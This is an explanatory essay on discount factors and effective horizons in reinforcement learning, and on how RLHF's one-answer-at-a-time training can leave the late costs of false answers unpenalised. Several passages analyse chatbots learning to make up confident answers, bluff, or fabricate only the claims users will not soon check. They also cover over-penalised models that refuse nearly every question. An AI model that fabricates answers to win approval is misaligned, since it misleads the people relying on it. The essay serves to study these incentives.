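# Discount factors, effective horizon and the delayed costs of false statements

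## How a discount factor sets how far ahead training looks

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems, such as game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots, by trial and error. The system acts, the result is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Often the score that matters comes late. A careless chess move may lose the game thirty moves later, and a chatbot's false answer may please the person who asked but do damage weeks later, when that person relies on it. Training therefore needs a rule for how much a later score counts relative to an earlier one. Most reinforcement learning sets this with a single number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor.

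### Rewards, returns and episodes

The learning system is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps temperature to action, and it starts close to random. Over many attempts, heating a cold room earns more reward than leaving it cold, so training shifts the policy toward heating cold rooms.

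The thermostat already has the problem of delay. Switching the heater on in a very cold room earns nothing at that step, because the room is still cold; the payoff comes several steps later. So training does not judge an action by its immediate reward. It uses the return, the sum of the rewards that follow the action, each weighted by the discount factor γ (gamma):

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + … = Σ γᵏ·r(t+k+1), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

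Here r(t+1) is the reward that arrives directly after the action at step t. It has weight 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Most environments are partly random, so training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes.

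Changing γ alone can change which action is best. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses between two branches, and the right-hand one pays 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 0, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 0 again at γ = 1. The left-hand branch is better when γ is very small, because the gain of 50 is discounted to almost nothing, and when γ is close to 1, because the loss almost cancels the gain. In between, the right-hand branch is better because the gain counts for noticeably more than the loss one step later. A false answer that earns approval first and causes trouble later follows the same pattern of a gain soon followed by a loss.

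Many tasks end, such as when a game finishes or a robot reaches the exit of a maze. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards, and rewards after it ends don't count. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives a conversation with a chatbot as an example of an episode whose length varies. The end of the episode and the discount factor separately limit how far ahead training looks. For example, in an episode of ten steps with γ = 1, training counts all ten rewards in full but ignores any reward that would come after the tenth step.

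One reason to discount, even when γ = 1 is allowed, is that undiscounted returns can be infinite. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 2, so the return can't rank them. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a more troubling case. An agent can wait as long as it likes before collecting a single reward, which is worth (k−1)/k at step k, or 1/2 at step 2 and 99/100 at step 100. Waiting another step always increases the reward, so with no discount and no final step, the best policy puts off collecting forever and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best time to collect is step 4.

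Hutter also explains why the weights shrink by the same factor at every step. With a constant factor, the best plan made today is still the best plan tomorrow, as long as nothing unexpected happens. People don't seem to discount this way. In the psychological and economic work Hutter cites, a day's delay matters more to people when the reward is near than when it is a year away. An agent that weighs delays like that can make a plan and then abandon it without having learned anything new.

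### The effective horizon

A discount factor of 0.99 does not look very informative. Adding up the weights turns it into a length of time. Call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same sum without its first term, so γS = S − 1. Solving for S gives

S = 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the weights on all steps in an infinite future add up to 100, the same as for 100 steps without discounting. This number, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, is the effective horizon.

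The same figure also follows if rewards are not discounted but the process has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping for good at every step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the chance that the process is still running after k steps is then γᵏ, exactly the weight that discounting puts on a reward k steps away. The average time until it stops is of the order of 1/(1 − γ), and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) relates the effective horizon to that expected stopping time. Training with γ = 0.99 therefore amounts to training for an interaction with a 1% chance of ending at each step.

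Rewards beyond the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps still count, because discounting reduces their weight gradually. The weights after the first n steps add up to γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is a share γⁿ of the total. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the rewards beyond it carry 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the total weight. The share is nearly the same for any γ close to 1, because it approaches 1/e, about 36.8%. At γ = 0.99 the weight on a single reward halves about every 69 steps, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, one 200 steps away 13%, and one 500 steps away less than 1%.

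| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Share of weight beyond it | Steps until half the weight is left | Steps until 1% is left | Weight on a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 7 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 14 | 90 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 69 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

Small changes to a discount factor near 1 have large effects. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon by ten, and a reward 100 steps away then counts for about nine tenths of its full value instead of about a third.

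The table's two middle columns of step counts correspond to stricter definitions. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most half the weight is left, which works out as ln 2 / ln(1/γ), and calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". At γ = 0.95 the two give 14 and 20 steps, and Hutter says that such an agent plans no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that leaves at most a small share ε of the weight, which is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives Hutter's definition.

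The ε version adds a bound on the error from ignoring later rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) multiplies the return by 1 − γ, which keeps the return between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range. Ignoring all rewards past the ε-effective horizon then changes the return by at most ε. For example, at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, ignoring all rewards after step 459 changes the return by at most 0.01.

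But the guarantee depends on rewards staying between 0 and 1. The horizon describes the discount weights, and how much a distant event matters also depends on its size. A loss 459 steps away that is a thousand times the size of an ordinary reward still weighs about as much as ten ordinary rewards now.

No horizon is right for everything. Hutter's example is that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe and definitely not enough for chess.

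### What counts as one step

All these horizons are counted in steps, and a step can be any unit, so "a horizon of 100" is meaningful only when the step is defined.

In Murphy's example, a step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the horizon in game time for the system OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. Each step lasts 0.133 seconds, and a discount factor of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of 180 seconds, or about 1,350 steps. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The corresponding discount factor is 0.999998, which gives a horizon of roughly 56 years by the 1/(1 − γ) rule.

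When each step is split into m shorter ones, replacing γ with its m-th root keeps the horizon the same in real time. A factor of 0.99 per day becomes about 0.9996 per hour. Keeping 0.99 when switching from days to hours would shrink the horizon from 100 days to about four.

For a chatbot, a step could be, for example, a token (a word or piece of a word), a conversation turn or a day. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is about a paragraph if steps are tokens, a very long conversation if they are turns, and more than three months if they are days.

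Whether a step is a day or a conversation turn affects how much a delayed consequence is discounted and whether it is counted at all. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a phone's warranty covers water damage, and the customer finds out three weeks later. If each step is a day and γ = 0.99, the discovery is 21 steps away and has a weight of 0.81. If each step is a turn, the three weeks add no steps. A complaint made in the same conversation is the next turn and has a weight of 0.99. A complaint made anywhere else never appears in the conversation, so it has no weight.

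### Human feedback and the contextual bandit

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases rewards on which answers people prefer. Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The difference between two scores usually determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores predict an even chance, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be preferred. In the third stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring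 answers, which are the ones people are predicted to prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The standard version of that third stage is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler pulls the lever on one of several machines and gets one payout, and the pull has no effect on what the machines do next. "Contextual" means that some clue about the situation is visible before the choice, as when a website picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks. Each action gets one immediate reward and has no later consequences, so the return is r(t+1). In RLHF the prompt is the context and the answer is the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a whole response then counts as one action with a single reward, whereas work on control problems such as robotics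 usually assumes that the score for a stretch of behaviour is a sum over its steps. In Lambert's account the prompts come from a fixed dataset, one prompt and one answer make a complete episode, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, likewise finds that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero from one answer to the next.

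### Three ways to lose a late cost

The customer with the wet phone liked the chatbot's answer and rated it highly. That rating is approval, the score a user or evaluator gives an answer when it arrives. The refused repair three weeks later is a late cost, the harm of a false statement that appears only when someone finds the error or acts on it. Training can omit a late cost in three ways.

If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, discounting gives a refusal 21 days after an approval a weight of about 0.11, so the refusal would have to be about nine times as bad as the approval was good to cancel it out. The refusal still counts towards the total, though, and a higher γ restores most of its weight.

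The delayed cost can fall after the episode ends. If the episode is the conversation and the customer never comes back to it, the refusal has a weight of zero. Raising γ, even to 1, doesn't change this, because the discount factor only weights rewards inside the episode. The episode would have to run for at least three weeks to include the refusal.

In other cases, nobody records the delayed cost of a false answer. The customer may pay another shop for the repair, or complain at a counter where the staff have no access to the chatbot's logs. The reward then includes no penalty for the false answer, so its return would consist only of its high rating, even with γ = 1 and an episode lasting a year.

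## A calculation: when does a false answer pay?

An invented example shows how the discount factor can determine whether an honest answer or a false one has the higher return. A user asks an assistant a question that it can't answer. If the assistant admits this, the user's approval is 0.2. If it makes up a confident answer, the approval is 1, but with probability 0.5 the user discovers d turns later that the answer was false, which brings a penalty of 10. Each step is one conversation turn. The episode is long enough to include the discovery and the training data record it, so only discounting can make the penalty negligible.

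### The honesty threshold

The honest answer has a return of 0.2. The false one has an expected return of 1 − 0.5 × 10 × γᵈ, or 1 − 5γᵈ. Honesty wins when

5γᵈ > 0.8, so γᵈ > 0.16, so d < ln 0.16 / ln γ.

| γ | Latest discovery at which honesty still wins | Return of the false answer if discovery comes after 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never wins | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 17 turns | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 35 turns | 0.62 |
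| 0.99 | 182 turns | −2.03 |
| 0.999 | 1,831 turns | −3.76 |

Suppose a false answer earns Δ more approval than an honest one, but with probability p users discover it d turns later, which reduces approval by C. The honest answer has the higher expected discounted approval when d < ln(pC/Δ) / ln(1/γ). Here pC/Δ is 5/0.8 = 6.25, and its logarithm is 1.83. For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is approximately 1 − γ, so the threshold is about 1.8/(1 − γ) turns, or 1.8 effective horizons.

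Because of that logarithm, increasing the cost raises the threshold very little. Doubling the cost, or the chance of discovery, adds 69 turns at γ = 0.99 and fewer than 7 at γ = 0.9. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the threshold by ten. But if the chance of discovery is below 8%, the expected cost is less than the extra approval of 0.8, so the false answer has the higher expected return even at γ = 1.

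The calculation also assumes that discovery always takes the same time. Suppose instead that half of the discoveries come after 10 turns and half after 590, which still averages 300. At γ = 0.99, the false answer earns more reward with a fixed delay of 300 turns, but the honest answer earns more with this mixture. This is because the early discoveries keep 90% of their weight, although the late ones keep only 0.3%. An assistant that could tell which claims users will check soon would therefore earn the most reward by answering those honestly and making up the rest.

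There is some evidence that training tends to end up with the answer that has the higher expected return, though this isn't guaranteed. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison with language models. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b without any check. Answering "buggy" requires an input on which the program fails, and earns r only if that input works, which happens with probability p. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff, and it has the higher expected reward when b > pr.

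Across seven set-ups with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no training run with pr > b collapsed, where collapse means giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Some runs with pr slightly below b also stayed honest, because the models got better at the honest task before bluffing took over. When the honest verdict was rewarded at random, with the same average reward, getting better at the task brought no extra reward, and all nine runs below the threshold collapsed. These experiments gave every reward immediately, so they support the comparison of payoffs but don't test the effect of delay.

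### A heavier penalty for falsehood

The obvious remedy is to penalise false answers so heavily that a true answer scores higher than a false one that wins approval. This is simplest when the trainers already know the right answer. *TruthRL* (2025) scores a model by adding weighted shares of correct answers and admissions of ignorance, then subtracting a weighted share of wrong answers. Discounting doesn't reduce the penalty, because it is applied as soon as the model answers.

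When the penalty has to wait for a user to discover the error, it must be larger than 0.8/(pγᵈ). The required penalty therefore grows as γ⁻ᵈ/p. At γ = 0.99:

| Turns until discovery | Smallest penalty if half of errors are discovered | Smallest penalty if 1 in 100 is discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 81 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 219 |
| 300 | 33 | 1,631 |
| 1,000 | 37,062 | 1.85 million |

The penalty has to be about 3.3 times the original 10 if discovery comes after 300 turns, and about 3,700 times the original if it comes after 1,000.

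Rare, large penalties also make learning noisy. Suppose users discover 1 false answer in 100, and the discounted penalty is 80, just enough to lower the average return to the 0.2 of an honest answer. Then 99 false answers score 1 and one scores −79. In a batch of 100 false answers, there is a 37% chance that users discover none. The training data then contain only successes, and training makes false answers more frequent. A batch with one discovery pushes training strongly against false answers. The standard deviation of a false answer's return is 0.8 when users discover half of them and 8 when they discover 1 in 100. Estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 64 false answers in the first case and more than 6,000 in the second.

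A penalty set for errors discovered late is also far too large for errors discovered early. If the penalty is 37,062 and the user notices the error on the next turn, its discounted value is about 36,700, compared with 1.6 after 1,000 turns. Yet the error noticed early probably did less harm, since the user had less time to rely on the answer. With this penalty, the assistant does better to say "I don't know" whenever the chance of an error that the user notices at once is above roughly 1 in 46,000, so it would refuse to answer nearly every question.

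Something similar happens with much smaller penalties. In the school mathematics set-up of Bottman and Oblomkov, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. A model that is right with probability p gains on average from answering only if λ is below p/(1 − p). Their model solved about 70% of the problems it tried before this training, which puts the limit at 2.3. In two runs with λ at about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In one run with λ at about 3, a little above the limit, it kept answering. Too large a reward for the honest verdict caused a related error in the code task. With pr at three times b, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

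A designer could instead make the penalty depend on the delay, setting it to γ⁻ᵈ times the harm for a discovery after d turns. Early and late discoveries would then count equally, which amounts to not discounting the harm at all. Raising γ is more direct. With the original penalty of 10, the honest answer has the higher return for discovery after 300 turns once γ is above about 0.994, and for discovery after 1,000 turns once it is above about 0.998.

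### A fork where more foresight first makes things worse

In the invented case, raising γ always makes honesty more attractive, because the approval comes first and is not discounted. If the gain is also delayed, raising γ can at first make the harmful choice more attractive.

This is what happens in the fork problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. The right branch, which gains 50 and then loses 50, has a return of 50γ(1 − γ). The factor γ is the weight on the gain, and 1 − γ is the share of it that remains after subtracting the loss one step later. The product is largest at γ = 0.5. The left branch pays 10 at once, so the right branch is better when

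γ² − γ + 0.2 < 0,

which holds for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore switches the agent from the harmless branch to the one that pays 50 and later costs 50.

The range gets wider when the loss comes later. If the loss came ten steps after the gain, the right branch would be worth 50γ(1 − γ¹⁰) and would have the higher value for γ between about 0.2 and 0.98. The rewards follow the same pattern when a false answer wins approval only at the end of a conversation, say in a customer survey, and causes a complaint some time later. A modest increase in γ could then make false answers more frequent.

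The left branch is better for every γ above 0.72. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1962 result by Blackwell that such a threshold always exists, meaning that some discount factor has a best policy that is also best for every larger one. The result doesn't determine how close to 1 that threshold is.

### Why designers don't simply set γ near 1

One reason is convergence. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next, and repeat this until the estimates settle. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows, as a step in a proof, that the largest change in the estimates in each round is at most γ times the largest change in the round before. This change can take 459 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size at γ = 0.99, and about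 ten times as many at 0.999. At γ = 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the changes shrink.

Longer horizons also make estimates noisier, because the return adds up more random rewards. If each reward carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in the return is 1/√(1 − γ²) times the noise in a single reward. That is 2.3 times at γ = 0.9, 7 times at 0.99 and 22 times at 0.999. The learner has to detect a late penalty against this noise.

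In practice, algorithms can fail well before γ reaches 1. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) tested TD3, an algorithm for problems such as controlling simulated robots, and found that it failed when γ went above 0.99, even on a task with a fixed end. The paper's method kept γ low and learned a substitute reward, chosen so that a short-sighted agent would still collect a high total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

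The result of Jiang and colleagues is more surprising: a shorter horizon can give better decisions even when computing power is no obstacle and only the long-run outcome counts. They use two discount factors. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, defines success and is fixed by the problem. The agent uses the other one, γ, to make its plan. It estimates from data how the world responds to each action, finds the best plan for that estimated world, and then has to act in the real one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

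(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2·R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n ).

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at this γ in some possible world with the same rewards.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the one used for evaluation, and it disappears when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ, because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² rises from 4 at γ = 0.5 to 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Intuitively, as Khetarpal and colleagues explain, model errors accumulate along the planned path, so a shorter path accumulates fewer.

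|Π| also grows with γ. At γ = 0, barring ties, only one policy can be best: taking the highest immediate reward everywhere. With γ close enough to 1, at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies can be. For ten situations and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. An agent choosing among so many policies with little data can pick one that suits accidents in the data, which is the familiar problem of overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number seems to grow gradually with γ, so a designer can adjust γ to control it.

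Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, using γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. On average, the best γ for planning was only about 0.4 to 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

The bound also gives a reason to avoid very large penalties, since R_max multiplies both terms. Shifting all rewards by a constant changes no decision, so only the range between the lowest and highest reward matters. Raising the penalty from 10 to 37,062 widens that range about 3,400 times. The second term shrinks only with the square root of n, so keeping it the same size would take more than ten million times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, and real problems may be much easier.

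It's less clear how far this applies to chatbots, because the agents in these experiments plan with an explicit model of a tiny world, and chatbot training usually doesn't use one. But the reason for the result still seems relevant, because chatbot training has very little data on what a false answer leads to hundreds of turns later. That reason weakens as more of this data accumulates.

Using a single γ for everything may be part of the problem. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a handful of situations can make a very high discount factor necessary, and suggests using different factors in different situations. In the invented case, only questions whose errors take 1,000 turns to surface need a γ of 0.998. The best horizon also depended on the task in the grid-world experiments in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. It was 16 to 32 steps for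 collecting scattered rewards, and 128 for a task that combined a distant, time-limited jackpot with small rewards nearby.

### Discount factors in language-model training

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1 and rarely try other values. Because an answer has a last token, the return stays finite without discounting. The reward often comes only at the end, for example when a program checks the solution to a problem. With γ = 0.99 per token, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would receive only 0.004% of that reward. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) objects to discounting because it would suppress the signal about correctness that the training is meant to use. Even with γ = 1, a return that covers only one answer gives no weight to anything that happens after the answer ends.

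Some researchers have tested different values of γ on tasks that take several turns. In *GEM* (2025), Liu, Sims and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Discounting helped because it rewarded speed, and lower values of γ brought the number of guesses closer to the five or six needed with repeated halving. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that a γ of 0.99 per turn worked well on a simulated shopping site, while in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) values below 1 hurt performance in a text adventure. These experiments measured rewards, turns or completed tasks, and none counted false statements.

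### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the discount factor and measured how many false statements result. With the payoffs from the invented case, such an experiment should find mostly false answers when discovery takes more than 17 turns at γ = 0.9, or more than 35 at γ = 0.95.

Existing work on deception in conversation varies things other than γ. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. The reward at the end of each conversation included a penalty based on how far the buyer's beliefs had moved from the truth. The trained model scored 0.11 on this measure of deception, against 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model, a reduction of 77.6%. It also scored lower on the sales task, at 0.40 against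 0.53. They compared training algorithms and reward functions, so the result shows that a penalty inside the episode can reduce deception, but not how its effect depends on γ.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) simulates a learning adviser that may gain by exaggerating. The paper sets the discount factor to 0 and reports that a positive one makes no qualitative difference. It could hardly make one in this model, because each new situation is independent of the last message and the people receiving advice don't stay around to punish a misleading adviser. A false message therefore has no later consequences for the adviser to discount.

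*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) varied γ and observed physical deception rather than false statements. An agent moving across a grid misled an observer by heading towards a decoy before turning to its real goal. At γ = 1, the penalty for the later steps of a detour was not discounted, so the agent had no incentive to pretend.

The closest evidence on confident errors comes from *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), in which agents can run tests before making a final choice. In a diagnosis task, each test subtracts 1 from the reward, a correct choice adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. Without discounting, an agent that values only reward ran about six tests and chose correctly 89% of the time, while an agent that also values information for its own sake ran about ten and chose correctly 97% of the time. At γ =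 0.9, both ran about six, and most of the difference returned between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. In this task, a short horizon therefore reduced checking only for the agent that also valued information.

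## InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2: fine-tuning with a discount factor of zero

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continues a given text, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. OpenAI used much the same procedure to make ChatGPT, as did Meta to make Llama 2. Each stage of the procedure deals with one answer at a time.

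### From rankings to scores

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model r learns from these pairs by minimising

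loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), averaged over all pairs.

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between their scores into a predicted probability that the contractor prefers y_w. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 (a predicted probability of 95%), and 3.05 if it trails by 3. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

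Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's commercial service, and the contractors who ranked the answers never had to act on them. OpenAI also told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking answers for training, so a contractor could rank an answer first even after noticing that it was false. OpenAI reversed these priorities for its final evaluations.

### Maximising the score without drifting too far

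In the last stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model in small steps to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and on average it equals β times a standard measure of difference between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. OpenAI set β to 0.02. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The penalty keeps training stable and makes it harder for the model to find answers that score well with the reward model but badly with people.

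The penalty gives little protection against false answers that people like. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.02, a lead of 0.1 in the score multiplies the odds of an answer by e⁵, or about 148. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the penalty depends only on how unusual an answer would have been for the original model. If that model was as likely to make something up as to admit ignorance, the penalty favours neither.

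### Three time scales

What discount factor does this procedure use? Some descriptions give 1 and others give 0. Both are right, because they count different steps.

| Time scale | One step | Discount factor | What happens to a late cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an answer | A token | Usually 1 | Every token shares fully in the answer's score |
| Between answers in a conversation | A turn | 0 in effect | A complaint in the next turn doesn't lower the score of the answer that caused it |
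| After the conversation | A day, for example | None, because there is no reward to discount | A refused repair three weeks later leaves no trace |

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the reward model evaluates finished answers, so the score arrives with the token that marks the end of the answer. OpenAI applied no discount across tokens (γ = 1) in InstructGPT, and neither does *PageLLM* (2025), a framework for optimising whole pages of content. Lambert finds a γ of 1 in "virtually all RLHF implementations" because the score applies to the whole response, which leaves no principled reason to give early tokens less credit.

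PPO code often contains a second number, λ, which is easy to mistake for the discount factor, γ. Lambert's example code sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 1. λ determines how much the algorithm relies on its own estimates for unfinished answers rather than on the final score. If those estimates are accurate, λ has no effect on which answers are best.

Across turns, the procedure is the contextual bandit described earlier. Ouyang and colleagues explain that in InstructGPT the episode ends after one answer. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, describes the same arrangement. A prompt may include earlier turns of a conversation, which the model can use, but its reward doesn't depend on what happens after its answer.

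According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main appeal of the bandit framing is that training doesn't have to explore how the environment reacts, because the reaction is always the same. Adding a given token to a given text does always produce the same longer text, but people may respond to the same answer with thanks, a further question or a complaint.

### Single comparisons say nothing about the discount factor

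In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) object to how InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow were trained. These systems hold conversations of many turns, but their training treats each turn as a separate bandit problem, which Knox and colleagues describe as "equivalent to setting the discount factor" to 0. They find no explanation for this choice and note that reward functions in sequential tasks are usually meant to be summed over the whole task.

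The data can't show which discount factor is right either. The usual assumption is that people compare two stretches of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of the discounted rewards within each stretch. Suppose each stretch were two turns long. A false answer earns 1, then −5 when the user complains, while an honest one earns 0.2 on each turn. The false stretch's partial return minus the honest one's is 0.8 − 5.2γ. The model of preferences predicts that people choose the false stretch 69% of the time at γ = 0 but only about 1% of the time at γ = 1, so their choices would contain some information about γ.

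If each stretch is a single answer, the partial return is just the first reward, since γ⁰ = 1. Every value of γ then fits the comparisons equally well and leads to the same learned reward. But changing γ while keeping that reward can change which policy is best, so the designer has to choose γ on other grounds.

### The regret reading

Despite these objections, Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the method works remarkably well. They suggest this is because people may be judging each answer by how far it falls short of the best available choice, rather than comparing immediate rewards.

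Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from situation s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from giving answer a and making the best choices afterwards. The regret of the answer is

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

It is 0 for the best answer and positive for any worse one. The chance that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₂ is then σ(regret(s, a₂) − regret(s, a₁)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V*(s) cancels out, leaving

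σ( Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₂) ).

Under this reading, the difference between two answers' scores reflects the difference in value between the complete futures that follow them. The evaluator has already counted the complaint on the next turn and the refused repair three weeks later. A model that picks the highest-scoring answer, as training with γ = 0 encourages, therefore also makes the best long-run choice. The reward model has learned the negative of regret, which is called the optimal advantage in reinforcement learning.

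Raising γ would add nothing if the scores are exactly the negative of regret. The best answer in every situation then scores 0, so future scores total 0 under a policy that always gives the best answer, and the future adds γ × 0 = 0 to the value of any answer now. The choice of how to weigh the future is now part of the evaluator's judgement instead of the training algorithm.

An example from the paper shows why the regret model is plausible. An agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both collect −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The regrets are 0 and 4 respectively, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what most people would choose.

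In 2022, Knox and others found that regret fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did. The experiments in the 2024 paper use small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences based on the regret model. They show what happens if people judge by regret, but they don't test whether people judge chatbot answers that way.

They do reveal a problem with raising γ while keeping an existing reward model. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the learned score of the best answer may be above or below 0. This makes no difference in a bandit, but when training adds up scores over many steps, a small surplus at each step rewards the agent for going on forever, and a small deficit rewards it for stopping early. In 1,080 learning runs, Knox and colleagues found that this kind of bias was a good predictor of whether summing the scores did better or worse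 than picking the highest one at each step. A chatbot trained on summed scores could similarly learn to drag out conversations or cut them short.

### What the evaluator has to foresee

Setting γ = 0 is harmless only if evaluators know roughly what each answer will lead to. The definition of regret implies this, since Q* includes everything that follows from the answer. People can often do this. For example, someone who reads a recipe without cooking times can tell that the cook will soon have to ask again. But when an evaluator doesn't recognise a false statement as false, nothing in the text points to the later harm.

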